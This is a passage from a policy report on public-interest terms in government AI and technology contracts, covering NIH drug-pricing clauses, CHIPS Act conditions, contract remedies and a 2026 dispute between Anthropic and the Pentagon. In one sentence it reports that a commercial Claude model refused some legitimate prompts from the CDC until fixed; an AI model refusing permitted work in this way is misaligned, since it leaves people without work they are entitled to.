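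Procurement law partly explains why governments don't attach public-interest terms more often. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 requires award criteria to relate to the subject matter of the contract, so officials would struggle to give marks for a materials laboratory in a competition to supply office software. A memorandum avoids that problem because the government buys nothing through it. Alternatively, the government could fund researchers' access through a separate grant, with that access as the subject matter.

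### Reasonable prices for publicly funded drugs

The best-known American attempt to require fair prices for products of public research comes from medicine. In the late 1980s patients protested against the cost of AZT, an early HIV drug, and its maker eventually cut the price under public pressure. In 1989 the Public Health Service, the parent body of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), began to require a pricing clause in cooperative research and development agreements, or CRADAs. Under a CRADA, a government laboratory and a company work on a project together, and the company can often get an exclusive licence to the results. The clause called for a reasonable relationship between a product's price, the public money invested in it and the public's health needs.

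The Los Angeles Times' *Health Agency Drops Reasonable-Price Rule on Shared-Research Drugs* reports that the reasonable-price clause set no formula for the price, and that drug companies threatened to stop working with the government. A company deciding whether to sign could not calculate what the clause would cost. For example, if it expected to earn $500 million from a drug and saw a 10% chance that officials would later force it to give up half, the clause would cost it $25 million in expected profit before anyone knew whether the drug worked.

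NIH dropped the clause in April 1995. It stated in its notice that no law required or expressly authorised the clause, and that the Bureau of Mines was the only other federal agency to use one. The NIH director, Harold Varmus, argued that the agency was restraining the development of new products to control the price of a rare breakthrough.

Opponents of price conditions often cite the increase in CRADAs that followed, from 32 in 1995 to 87 in 1996 and 153 in 1997. Love (2021), in *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH*, objects that most of the increase came from "materials CRADAs", which NIH began to sign in 1996. These resemble the simpler agreements that laboratories use to transfer research materials. Love works for Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines. The table uses his yearly counts, which separate materials CRADAs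 from standard ones.

| Years | Standard CRADAs per year | Materials CRADAs per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 (clause introduced) | 42 | none | 42 |
| 1990–1995 (clause in force) | 32 | none | 32 |
| 1996 | 44 | 43 | 87 |
| 1997 | 32 | 121 | 153 |
| 1996–2001 (average) | 41 | 83 | 124 |

The combined count of agreements almost quadrupled between the two six-year periods, but the number of standard agreements rose only 28%. Love is clearly right that the combined count exaggerates the effect. He overstates his case, though, by concentrating on 1997, when NIH signed as many standard agreements as in 1995. In three of the next four years it signed more than 40.

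NIH signed about 3.3 standard agreements per billion dollars of its budget in 1990–1995 and 2.7 in 1996–2001, so by this measure companies were no more willing to sign them after the clause was removed. Growth before the clause suggests that it did deter companies, since the number of standard agreements roughly doubled each year, from 4 in 1986 to 42 in 1989, and then stopped growing. But Congress had only created CRADAs in 1986, and a new kind of agreement often spreads quickly before it levels off. The counts are consistent with a modest deterrent effect or none, and they don't show the collapse and recovery that critics describe.

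The counts also don't show whether the clause was worthwhile, because one abandoned project on an important drug could matter more than ten minor agreements, and they don't measure what patients paid. NIH could have kept a narrower clause. BioWorld's *The reasonable pricing clause controversy* reports that an advisory panel in 1994 discussed applying the clause selectively, according to each project's risk, and exempting research on rare diseases. Love notes that NIH sometimes has a great deal to offer in negotiations, and the government did get pricing provisions into several contracts under Operation Warp Speed, its programme for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. A government that lends a developer scarce computing could similarly set a price condition only for the largest projects and write the maximum price, or a formula for it, into the agreement.

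### Profit sharing and other duties for chipmakers

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for semiconductor manufacturing in the United States. The Department of Commerce added several conditions when it invited applications in 2023. A company that asked for more than $150 million had to explain how its workers would get childcare. A company that received more than $150 million had to share part of any returns that exceeded its forecasts by an agreed margin, with the shared amount capped at 75% of its award. Commerce also favoured applicants that promised not to buy back their shares for five years.

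Suppose a company receives $2 billion for a factory that it expects to return $10 billion, and agrees to pay the government half of any returns above $12 billion, up to a cap of $1.5 billion. If the factory returns $14 billion, the company pays $1 billion. If it returns $18 billion, half the excess is $3 billion, but the company pays only $1.5 billion because of the cap. The term also discourages companies from exaggerating their need for help, because a company that forecasts low returns to win a larger grant is more likely to have to share profits later.

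Critics thought the government was attaching too many goals to one subsidy. In 2023, the columnist Ezra Klein called the approach "everything-bagel liberalism" and argued that each extra goal made it harder to build anything. Mark Liu, then chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said that year that his company could not accept some of the conditions. But TSMC signed for up to $6.6 billion in November 2024 and agreed to profit sharing and a five-year limit on buybacks, with exceptions. Intel signed for up to $7.9 billion the same month and also accepted a buyback limit. A developer's public objection to a term therefore does not reliably predict whether it will sign, at least when the subsidy is worth billions of dollars.

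The Trump administration renegotiated Intel's agreement in August 2025, after Intel had received $2.2 billion. The government converted the remaining $5.7 billion, plus $3.2 billion from a separate defence programme, into a stake of about 10% in the company. In return, it gave up the profit-sharing terms and its right to reclaim the money it had already paid. It also dropped the project milestones that Intel would have had to reach before receiving the rest.

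The trade was not obviously bad for taxpayers. Under profit sharing they would have received something only if a factory did much better than forecast, whereas the value of shares rises and falls with investors' expectations for Intel. But the public was also paying for factories, and the government gave up much of its ability to make sure Intel built them. The duties Congress wrote into the statute were more durable, because Commerce cannot negotiate them away. Intel still may not spend the subsidy on dividends or buybacks.

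### Can contracts take the place of legislation?

Tillipman calls the American approach to military AI "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for questions such as domestic surveillance and lethal targeting. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can change it without public debate. OpenAI added its surveillance terms in March 2026, after hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position and users had organised a boycott. Sam Altman announced the terms in a post on X. They gave Americans more protection, but the parties could remove them just as quickly without having to tell anyone.

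Competition makes this worse, because a developer that insists on a limit may lose the work to a rival that doesn't, leaving the people the limit was meant to protect no safer. Altman told his staff that at least one other company, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." A statute would bind the government whichever developer it chose. Tillipman adds that the administration is removing procurement rules that no statute requires, so more depends on what the parties to each contract negotiate.

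The case for contracts is partly that they can be faster than legislation. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force more than three years later. South Korea went from announcing its competition to LG's open release in about 13 months. A contract can also be more specific, because it has to fit only one project. The Korean ministry could score each team's licence individually, so it didn't need a legal definition of openness for the whole industry.

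*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes using contracts as a step towards law. A developer would first publish who inside the company can stop a model's training or release. A contract would then give an outsider the same authority, and legislation would later make the arrangement permanent. The paper compares fifty older control mechanisms, from football referees to stock exchange trading halts, and finds that nearly all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Banking supervision, for instance, started as an agreement among the banks and later became compulsory.

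These examples are less persuasive than their number suggests, because people remember the mechanisms that lasted. NIH's pricing clause also began as one agency's rule, and it disappeared after six years without becoming law. A fair test would cover every voluntary rule that companies and agencies adopted, including those they quietly dropped. But Rosenbacke and colleagues do not claim that a contract is enough, so they disagree with Tillipman mainly about whether it is a useful place to start.

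Whether a public-interest term works probably depends on who would suffer if it were broken. If a developer fails to release a model that the government paid for, officials will notice and can stop the next payment. If an agency uses a model to track protesters, as in the earlier example, the protesters may never find out, and the official who would have to complain works for that agency. Contracts are therefore much better suited to enforcing what a developer owes the government than to limiting how an agency uses a model.

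Congress can also fix a few duties in statute and let officials negotiate the rest, as it did for chipmakers. For AI, it could forbid certain uses outright and require agencies to publish the public-interest terms they agree with developers, along with any later changes. A minister or secretary could still drop a term that had become too expensive, but would have to do so publicly.

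## How can each side enforce the terms?

A limit on use or a promise of notice has little effect if nobody can act on a breach. American contract rules give the government many more ways to respond than they give a developer. A developer can partly offset this by running the model itself. The government can also apply pressure outside the contract, as it did to Anthropic in 2026.

### Remedies in the contract

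The table lists the usual remedies under the standard American rules for commercial purchases, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Remedy | What the government can do | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld payment | Refuse to pay for faulty work, or deduct a debt from later bills | Collect interest on late payments, but usually keep working |
| Service credits | Take the refund that the contract sets | Nothing comparable |
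| Notice and cure | Demand a repair by a deadline, often 10 days away | Complain, with little to threaten |
| Damages | Claim its losses | Claim its losses through the disputes process |
| Termination for convenience | End the contract at any time, paying for finished work and reasonable closing costs | Leave early only if the contract allows it |
| Termination for cause | End the contract and charge the developer for the extra cost of a replacement | Leave only if the contract allows it |
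| Exclusion from future work | Give a poor performance rating, or bar the company from federal contracts, usually for up to three years | Decline to bid |

The government can use most of these remedies first and leave the developer to challenge them. The Contract Disputes Act governs claims under FAR contracts. A developer takes its claim to the contracting officer, who works for the agency it is complaining about. It can then appeal to a board or to the Court of Federal Claims. Tillipman notes that the developer typically has to keep performing in the meantime, and that its remedy is usually money, months or years after the disputed use. GSA's standard commercial terms have traditionally applied the same rule to software licences, so a supplier that thinks an agency has broken its licence may not suspend the agency's rights while it pursues a claim.

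Money is a poor remedy when an agency uses a model in a way the contract prohibits. If an agency pays every bill but breaks a ban on tracking named individuals, the developer may lose staff and customers as a result, but it would struggle to prove how many or what they were worth. A court that hears a contract claim against the government generally won't order the agency to stop. An agency can more easily prove its own losses when a developer breaches, because it can point to wages and the price of a replacement.

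Who owes money, and how much, also depends on the kind of termination. Suppose an agency ends a $1.2 million one-year contract after four months. If it terminates for convenience, it pays $400,000 for the finished work and perhaps $50,000 in closing costs, and the developer loses its profit on the other eight months. If it terminates for cause and a replacement for those eight months costs $1 million instead of $800,000, the developer owes the extra $200,000. If the developer later proves it did nothing wrong, the standard terms treat the termination as one for convenience, so the developer still doesn't recover its lost profit.

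An other transaction agreement can correct much of this imbalance. The Contract Disputes Act does not cover these agreements, so the parties can design their own remedies. A developer could ask for the right to suspend one disputed use while the rest of the service continues, and for a ruling within ten days by someone neither side employs. But a developer that does not negotiate a dispute procedure may lack even the slow one that comes with a FAR contract. OpenAI says it can end its Pentagon agreement over a breach, but as Washington Technology cautioned, the value of that right depends on notice, cure and dispute terms that OpenAI has not published.

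A right to leave may also fail when the military depends on the model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

### Who controls the model

A developer that runs a model on its own cloud can stop a forbidden use without going to court, because its classifiers can block the request immediately. It is then up to the agency to complain. If the government has its own copy of the model, officials can ignore a contractual limit until someone sues, and the developer may never find out.

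Anthropic was in the weaker position. According to evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the government did not dispute, Anthropic could not read prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. Claude Gov, the version for national security work, had a monitoring tool that gave each prompt a risk score, but the tool could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". This evidence contradicts thezvi's account that Anthropic's engineers could monitor the military's queries.

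This supports OpenAI's claim to have the more enforceable agreement, provided its cloud service and classifiers work as it describes. Even then, the Pentagon may not have promised to respect these safeguards. Sam Altman told employees he hoped the government would want OpenAI's models "even if our safety stack annoys them", which Tillipman interprets as a sign that the government merely tolerates the arrangement.

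Refusals trained into a model remain after delivery unless a government that holds the weights retrains the model to remove them. But they can block legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

### What each side needs to see

To detect a forbidden use, a developer needs the prompts and answers, or at least the warnings from its classifiers, and an employee cleared to read them. It also needs to know something about how officials used the answers. On a classified network, an engineer who discovers a breach can't describe it to colleagues who lack clearance or put the details in an open court filing. An agreement for classified work could solve part of this problem by naming an official outside the operational unit, such as the department's inspector general,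 to receive the engineer's report.

Without such a channel, the developer has to ask around, and the Pentagon held this against Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation. The court record doesn't show what worried the executive, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use.

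To detect a breach by its supplier, an agency needs a record of the exact model version in use, a log of changes to the model's settings, and test results from before and after each change. The Pentagon is well placed to get this evidence on classified networks. It and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before the Pentagon installs it, and Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests. The tests can't rule out every breach, because a model could still behave badly on a prompt the testers didn't try. An agency that uses a hosted service has less control, because the developer can replace the model without changing the product's name.

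### A breach from start to finish

Suppose the disability agency from earlier examples uses a hosted service, and its contract requires 30 days' notice before the developer replaces the model. To save money, the developer moves the agency's requests to a smaller model without telling anyone.

Every Monday the agency runs the same 400 old claims through the service. Its staff have already recorded the key facts in each claim, so software can check the new summaries against them. The test uses 20 million tokens, which cost $80. The service normally gets 380 of the claims right, but this Monday it gets 360, a drop too large to be chance. The agency has processed about 8,000 claims since Tuesday. If the test is representative, about 400 more of those claims than usual have faulty summaries.

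The agency suspends use and asks what changed. The developer admits switching to a smaller model but says it didn't owe 30 days' notice because the smaller model is only a new version of the old one. A contract that defined a replacement by the model's version number would settle this dispute. The agency sends a cure notice giving the developer ten days to restore the old model, and the developer does so before the deadline.

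The agency gets no service credits, because the contract grants them only for downtime and the service never went down, but it can seek damages. Rerunning the 8,000 claims on the restored model costs $1,600 in tokens. In 1,200 cases the new summary differs from the old one in some important way, and staff spend 15 minutes on each, which takes 300 hours and costs $15,000. The agency withholds the next $8,000 it owes and seeks the remaining $8,600 from the developer. The developer may care more about the poor performance rating than about the money.

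If the developer had refused to restore the model, the agency could have terminated for cause. Suppose a comparable service cost $12,000 a month instead of $8,000, and the contract had six months left. The agency could claim another $24,000, but it would lose that part of its claim if a board later decided that the developer had not broken the contract.

This breach could hardly happen with Claude Gov, because Anthropic can't replace the model without the Pentagon's approval.

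### Why outsiders usually can't sue

Officers may have rejected some of the 400 claims because of the faulty summaries. The claimants can appeal those decisions, but they usually can't sue the developer for failing to give notice. Normally only the parties can enforce a contract, unless they intended to give someone else that right. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug companies had signed agreements with the federal government that capped their prices for certain health facilities. The Supreme Court did not let a county that ran such facilities sue the companies for overcharging.

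If an agency breaches a contract by tracking people, they can sue under the Constitution or a privacy statute rather than the contract, if they can show that the agency tracked them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who sued could not show that the government would certainly intercept their communications.

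The False Claims Act lets a whistleblower sue a dishonest supplier on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered, but it offers nothing comparable against an agency that breaks a limit on use. A contract could let affected people sue, though neither the agency nor the developer has much reason to agree to that.

### Pressure from outside the contract

On 24 February 2026, Secretary Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that his options included using the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions if it refused to accept "all lawful uses" by the Pentagon's deadline three days later. The act lets the president make companies accept and prioritise defence orders.

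He did not carry out this threat, so no court has decided whether the law allows it. The Commerce Department's rules under the act generally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that it had never supplied a version of Claude without those limits. The government would probably have answered that it wanted the same model on different terms.

In a social media post on 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The post cited no statute and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase the technology out. Agencies including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission acted within days.

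Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this ban would have prevented a caterer at an army base from using Claude to plan its own menus. The government later conceded that it had no statutory basis for the ban.

The formal supply chain risk designation came on 3 March, under two different statutes. Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

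| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered, besides sabotage and malicious functions | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

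### The court cases

Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, leaving the Pentagon with "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also claimed that Anthropic wanted to approve operations. He later explained that Anthropic had suggested in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits.

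Anthropic answered that it had no way to interfere with a deployed model and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It argued that the government was punishing the company for its public statements. Michael's fear of a mid-operation shutdown applies more to a service on a developer's own cloud than to Claude Gov.

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction against the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the § 3252 designation. Anthropic got the injunction in 17 days because it had sued under the Constitution and administrative law, which allow a court to order the government to stop. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

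The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness" and said the military needed full access to any Anthropic model in its sensitive systems, Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

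On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could access deployed models, and accepted that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" AI. It relied instead on its loss of trust in Anthropic. Judge Lin held that § 3252 covers covert sabotage, not open disagreement about contract terms, and that Hegseth had not properly considered milder measures. She also found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic a chance to respond beforehand. She rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

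She had good evidence of retaliation. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a possible contract, writing "I think we are very close here," which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, Thayer (2026) argued against the judge's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He agreed that invoking national security should not end judicial review, but thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

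On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit took a view closer to his. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The majority said a supplier's motive doesn't matter under § 4713. It also accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude entirely without reviewing its uses one system at a time, and that Anthropic's chance to object afterwards was enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push software updates, and on past refusals that the company had since fixed. The point about updates looks weak given the California evidence that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to install it.

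Both readings of the statutes can be right because the wording differs. The First Amendment rulings are much harder to reconcile. Judge Lin found that the government acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that it did so because Anthropic refused a contract term. The majority pointed out that the Pentagon had kept doing business with the company through years of its public advocacy on AI safety.

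Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the words around it do. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced a restriction the government disliked. National Law Review gives the example of an online software supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying. On the majority's reading, this ordinary contract remedy could become grounds for excluding the company that holds it. A developer's classifiers would seem to carry the same risk, since they also stop a system from performing certain tasks.

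On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

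At the start of December 2026, no decision on the petition had been publicly reported, so one designation of Anthropic had been struck down and the other was still in force. The California court has made its injunction permanent, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, and civilian agencies can again buy Claude through GSA. But the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it "as part of the performance of" a covered contract. Contractors don't know exactly what that phrase covers. It clearly applies to a company that uses Claude to write software for a weapon, but it may not apply to one whose payroll program runs on Claude.

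## What gives each side leverage, and who can afford to leave?

The side that would lose less from a failed negotiation can hold out longer for the terms it wants. By that measure, Anthropic looked strong when its talks with the Pentagon collapsed in February 2026. The Pentagon agreement made up a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue, and the military had no other frontier model on its classified networks. But the Pentagon could damage Anthropic's sales to other customers, and within a few months it had signed other suppliers.

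### What Anthropic stood to lose

The agreement had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so even the full ceiling came to about 0.7% of that. The $2 million the Pentagon had committed came to less than 0.01% a year. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that, according to the company's stock market prospectus, contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue. Most of the rest comes from private business, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reported more than 300,000 business customers in March.

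These shares understate what was at risk. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the much larger estimates that Anthropic's executives gave the court when the company sued in March.

| Business at risk | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million in annual recurring revenue |
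| All expected public sector business in 2026 | More than $500 million in annual recurring revenue |
| Sales to defence contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon | A loss of 50% to 100% |
| The whole company | A loss of "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue |

A loss of $2 billion would have been 14% of the February run rate and 20 times the Pentagon's yearly ceiling. The executives also said that a financial technology company halved a $10 million contract because of the dispute. A partner replaced Claude with a rival model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which they said cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected later sales. According to the executives, over 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the dispute meant for them.

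Anthropic had an incentive to give the court high figures. Its largest estimate also depended on how many customers would broadly interpret Secretary Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. A judge blocked the ban later that month. Four days before the lawsuit, Amodei (2026) had told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of them were unaffected. He was describing the designation's legal reach, while the executives were predicting how nervous customers would behave.

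Anthropic could lose more users than the supply chain risk designation covers, because defence contractors may find it easier to drop Claude entirely. Fortune (2026) reported that the designation requires contractors to certify that they don't use Anthropic's models in their Pentagon work. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), they have to do this only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Suppose a contractor has 1,000 engineers who write software with Claude, 200 of them on Pentagon projects. It could keep Claude for the other 800, but it would then have to pay for two tools, train staff on both and prove that nobody used Claude on Pentagon work. If it drops Claude for everyone, Anthropic loses 1,000 users, although the designation covers only 200 of them.

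Giving in would also have hurt Anthropic. If it had accepted unrestricted military use and customers worth 0.7% of its revenue had left in protest, it would have lost as much as the Pentagon could have paid it under the contract. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google had publicly supported its position, so a reversal might also have made it harder to recruit and keep researchers. But Anthropic had already paid for security clearances and for a model adapted to classified work, neither of which is much use with other customers. It also expected government business to grow to several billion dollars within five years, so over that period the contract was worth far more to Anthropic than its ceiling.

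Anthropic's finance chief warned the court that the government's actions would make it more expensive for the company to raise money. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, more than any company before it, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report. Anthropic maintains that the exclusion has cost it billions in missed business, a figure no court has confirmed. Its prospectus also warns that customers may delay purchases, give them up or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

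Officials can also put pressure on a listed company through its share price. The day after Anthropic's listing, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the shares were trading at about $88 that morning, down from a close of $97.17. They had already fallen from a high of $115.10 the day before, so it is hard to say whether the interview affected the price.

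Outside shareholders would struggle to make Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders gets 50.1% of the votes on most questions, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board.

### What the government stood to lose

Four frontier developers had agreements with the Pentagon in 2025, but its leverage in a dispute depends on how many could take over the work. A replacement needs security approval, connections to the government's data and tests on the tasks it will perform. Fortune (2026) described Claude in March 2026 as the only frontier model running on classified military networks, so the Pentagon had one supplier for secret work.

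Michael has since said this would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the one model could have fallen behind its competitors. A qualified second supplier is useful even if it gets little work. In the earlier bargaining example, a weaker alternative lowered the price from 90 to 72.5. An open-weight model that the government runs itself can serve the same purpose.

Switching is expensive even for an ordinary civilian agency. The agency with 10,000 employees described earlier pays OpenAI $1.2 million a year if its staff make moderate use of ChatGPT. Suppose it moves to another service that is just as good, and has to cover these costs:

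- each employee spends five hours rebuilding prompts and learning the new tool, which costs $2.5 million at $50 an hour;
- experts spend 500 hours testing the new model on one important task, which costs $50,000 at $100 an hour;
- the agency pays OpenAI for another two months while security officials approve the replacement, which costs $200,000.

Switching would cost the agency $2.75 million in total, more than two years of bills. A rival that charged 20% less would save it $240,000 a year, so the move would take over 11 years to pay for itself. OpenAI could therefore raise its price considerably before the agency had a financial reason to leave. Nearly all of the cost is staff time, which doesn't appear in the software budget, so the officials who negotiate the renewal may not realise how weak their position is. If half the employees already used both services, the cost would fall to $1.5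 million.

### The Pentagon's exit from Claude

On 27 February 2026, Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the department's chief information officer ordered officials on 6 March to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The deadline was therefore 2 September. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, so the Pentagon had to replace the model during a war.

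The agreements of 1 May gave the Pentagon seven other companies to draw on for classified networks, but signing them did not replace Claude. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June. On 10 September, after both deadlines had passed, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

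The Pentagon came close to meeting this later target. On 5 October it told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* carries the same statement. The BBC had asked because several people, including former defence officials and contractors, said the military was still using Claude the week before. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of the BBC's report, reports that they described Claude as a critical tool for sorting large amounts of information, including for operations against Iran. If they are right, the exit took about seven months and missed the original deadline by at least a month.

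Much of the delay involved Palantir's Maven platform. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, a former defence official, said that Claude was too deeply integrated into Maven for the Pentagon to remove it quickly, and that such models are "not just plug and play". But Michael said all the Maven work had moved "months ago". Both accounts could be true if other classified systems held up the last 10%, but the BBC's sources specifically named Maven.

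Michael did not say how much the move from Claude cost. He said it had "been great", that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that they found xAI's Grok far faster than either. He had led the fight with Anthropic, so his praise for its replacements is weak evidence. A former senior official remembered concern within the department about moving from Claude to OpenAI and other tools.

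Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's own software, which did not let staff build AI agents (programs that carry out several steps by themselves) or connect a model to their inboxes, so the gap is weak evidence of what the Pentagon lost by leaving Anthropic. To measure what it gained or lost by switching models, the Pentagon could give the old and new ones the same intelligence tasks and compare the results.

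The Pentagon could leave on its own schedule partly because Anthropic could not shut down Claude Gov, so the military kept a working model while it tested others. A buyer in the same position that used a service on the developer's own cloud, like the one OpenAI now supplies, would need the developer's cooperation for those seven months.

### Mythos and the return to civilian agencies

Claude Mythos, the restricted model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, made it harder for the government to avoid Anthropic altogether. In May, Michael told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" and that the whole government, not only the Pentagon, was dealing with it. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon employees used Mythos models throughout the dispute.

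Relations with the White House improved in the autumn. President Trump had Amodei to dinner in September, and TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish account of the BBC's findings, reports that the two met twice in the week before the Pentagon's October statement. These meetings did not settle the dispute over military use. On CNBC in November, Michael complained that Anthropic's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development, which goes well beyond the two exceptions Amodei had defended in public. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and said it was not used for the tasks Anthropic refuses. His answer is narrower than the October statement and could be consistent with using Claude for defensive work on software flaws.

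Civilian agencies went in the other direction. FedScoop's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* reported that, as of 17 September, GSA's website showed Anthropic's one-dollar offer, due to end that month, running until 31 October. Four days before the extended offer expired, GSA and Anthropic announced the 40% discount on metered use. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* described the company's relationship with officials outside the Pentagon as apparently solid. GSA's price list of 25 November included Claude and four rivals.

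Anthropic gave a smaller discount than the 50% OpenAI had agreed to, so the dispute doesn't seem to have forced it to win back government business with a larger price cut. Agencies were also using Claude more. According to Anthropic's own figures, reported in MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*, about 500 federal, state and local bodies use it, and federal civilian use grew 20-fold in a year. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it intended to buy Claude models without a competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). An agency that says publicly that only one supplier will do loses much of its bargaining power with that supplier.

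Certain Claude models on Amazon's cloud are also still authorised for the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified work. If a later secretary lifted the ban, those models would not have to restart the approval process.

### Why AI firms take or avoid defence work

A government's leverage also depends on how many developers want its business. Andrew Bowne, a lawyer in the US military, studied this for the Pentagon in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (2023). He surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms of different sizes, ages and locations, some with experience of defence work and some without, then interviewed a sample of them about the reasons for their answers.

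The survey asked firms how much they cared about factors such as quick awards, contact with the product's users, negotiable intellectual property rights and the chance to contribute to national security. It asked them to compare the Pentagon with commercial customers on cost and difficulty. It also covered ethics, including whether firms trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically, whether they would be comfortable with lethal uses of their technology, and whether they feared that defence work would hurt their image.

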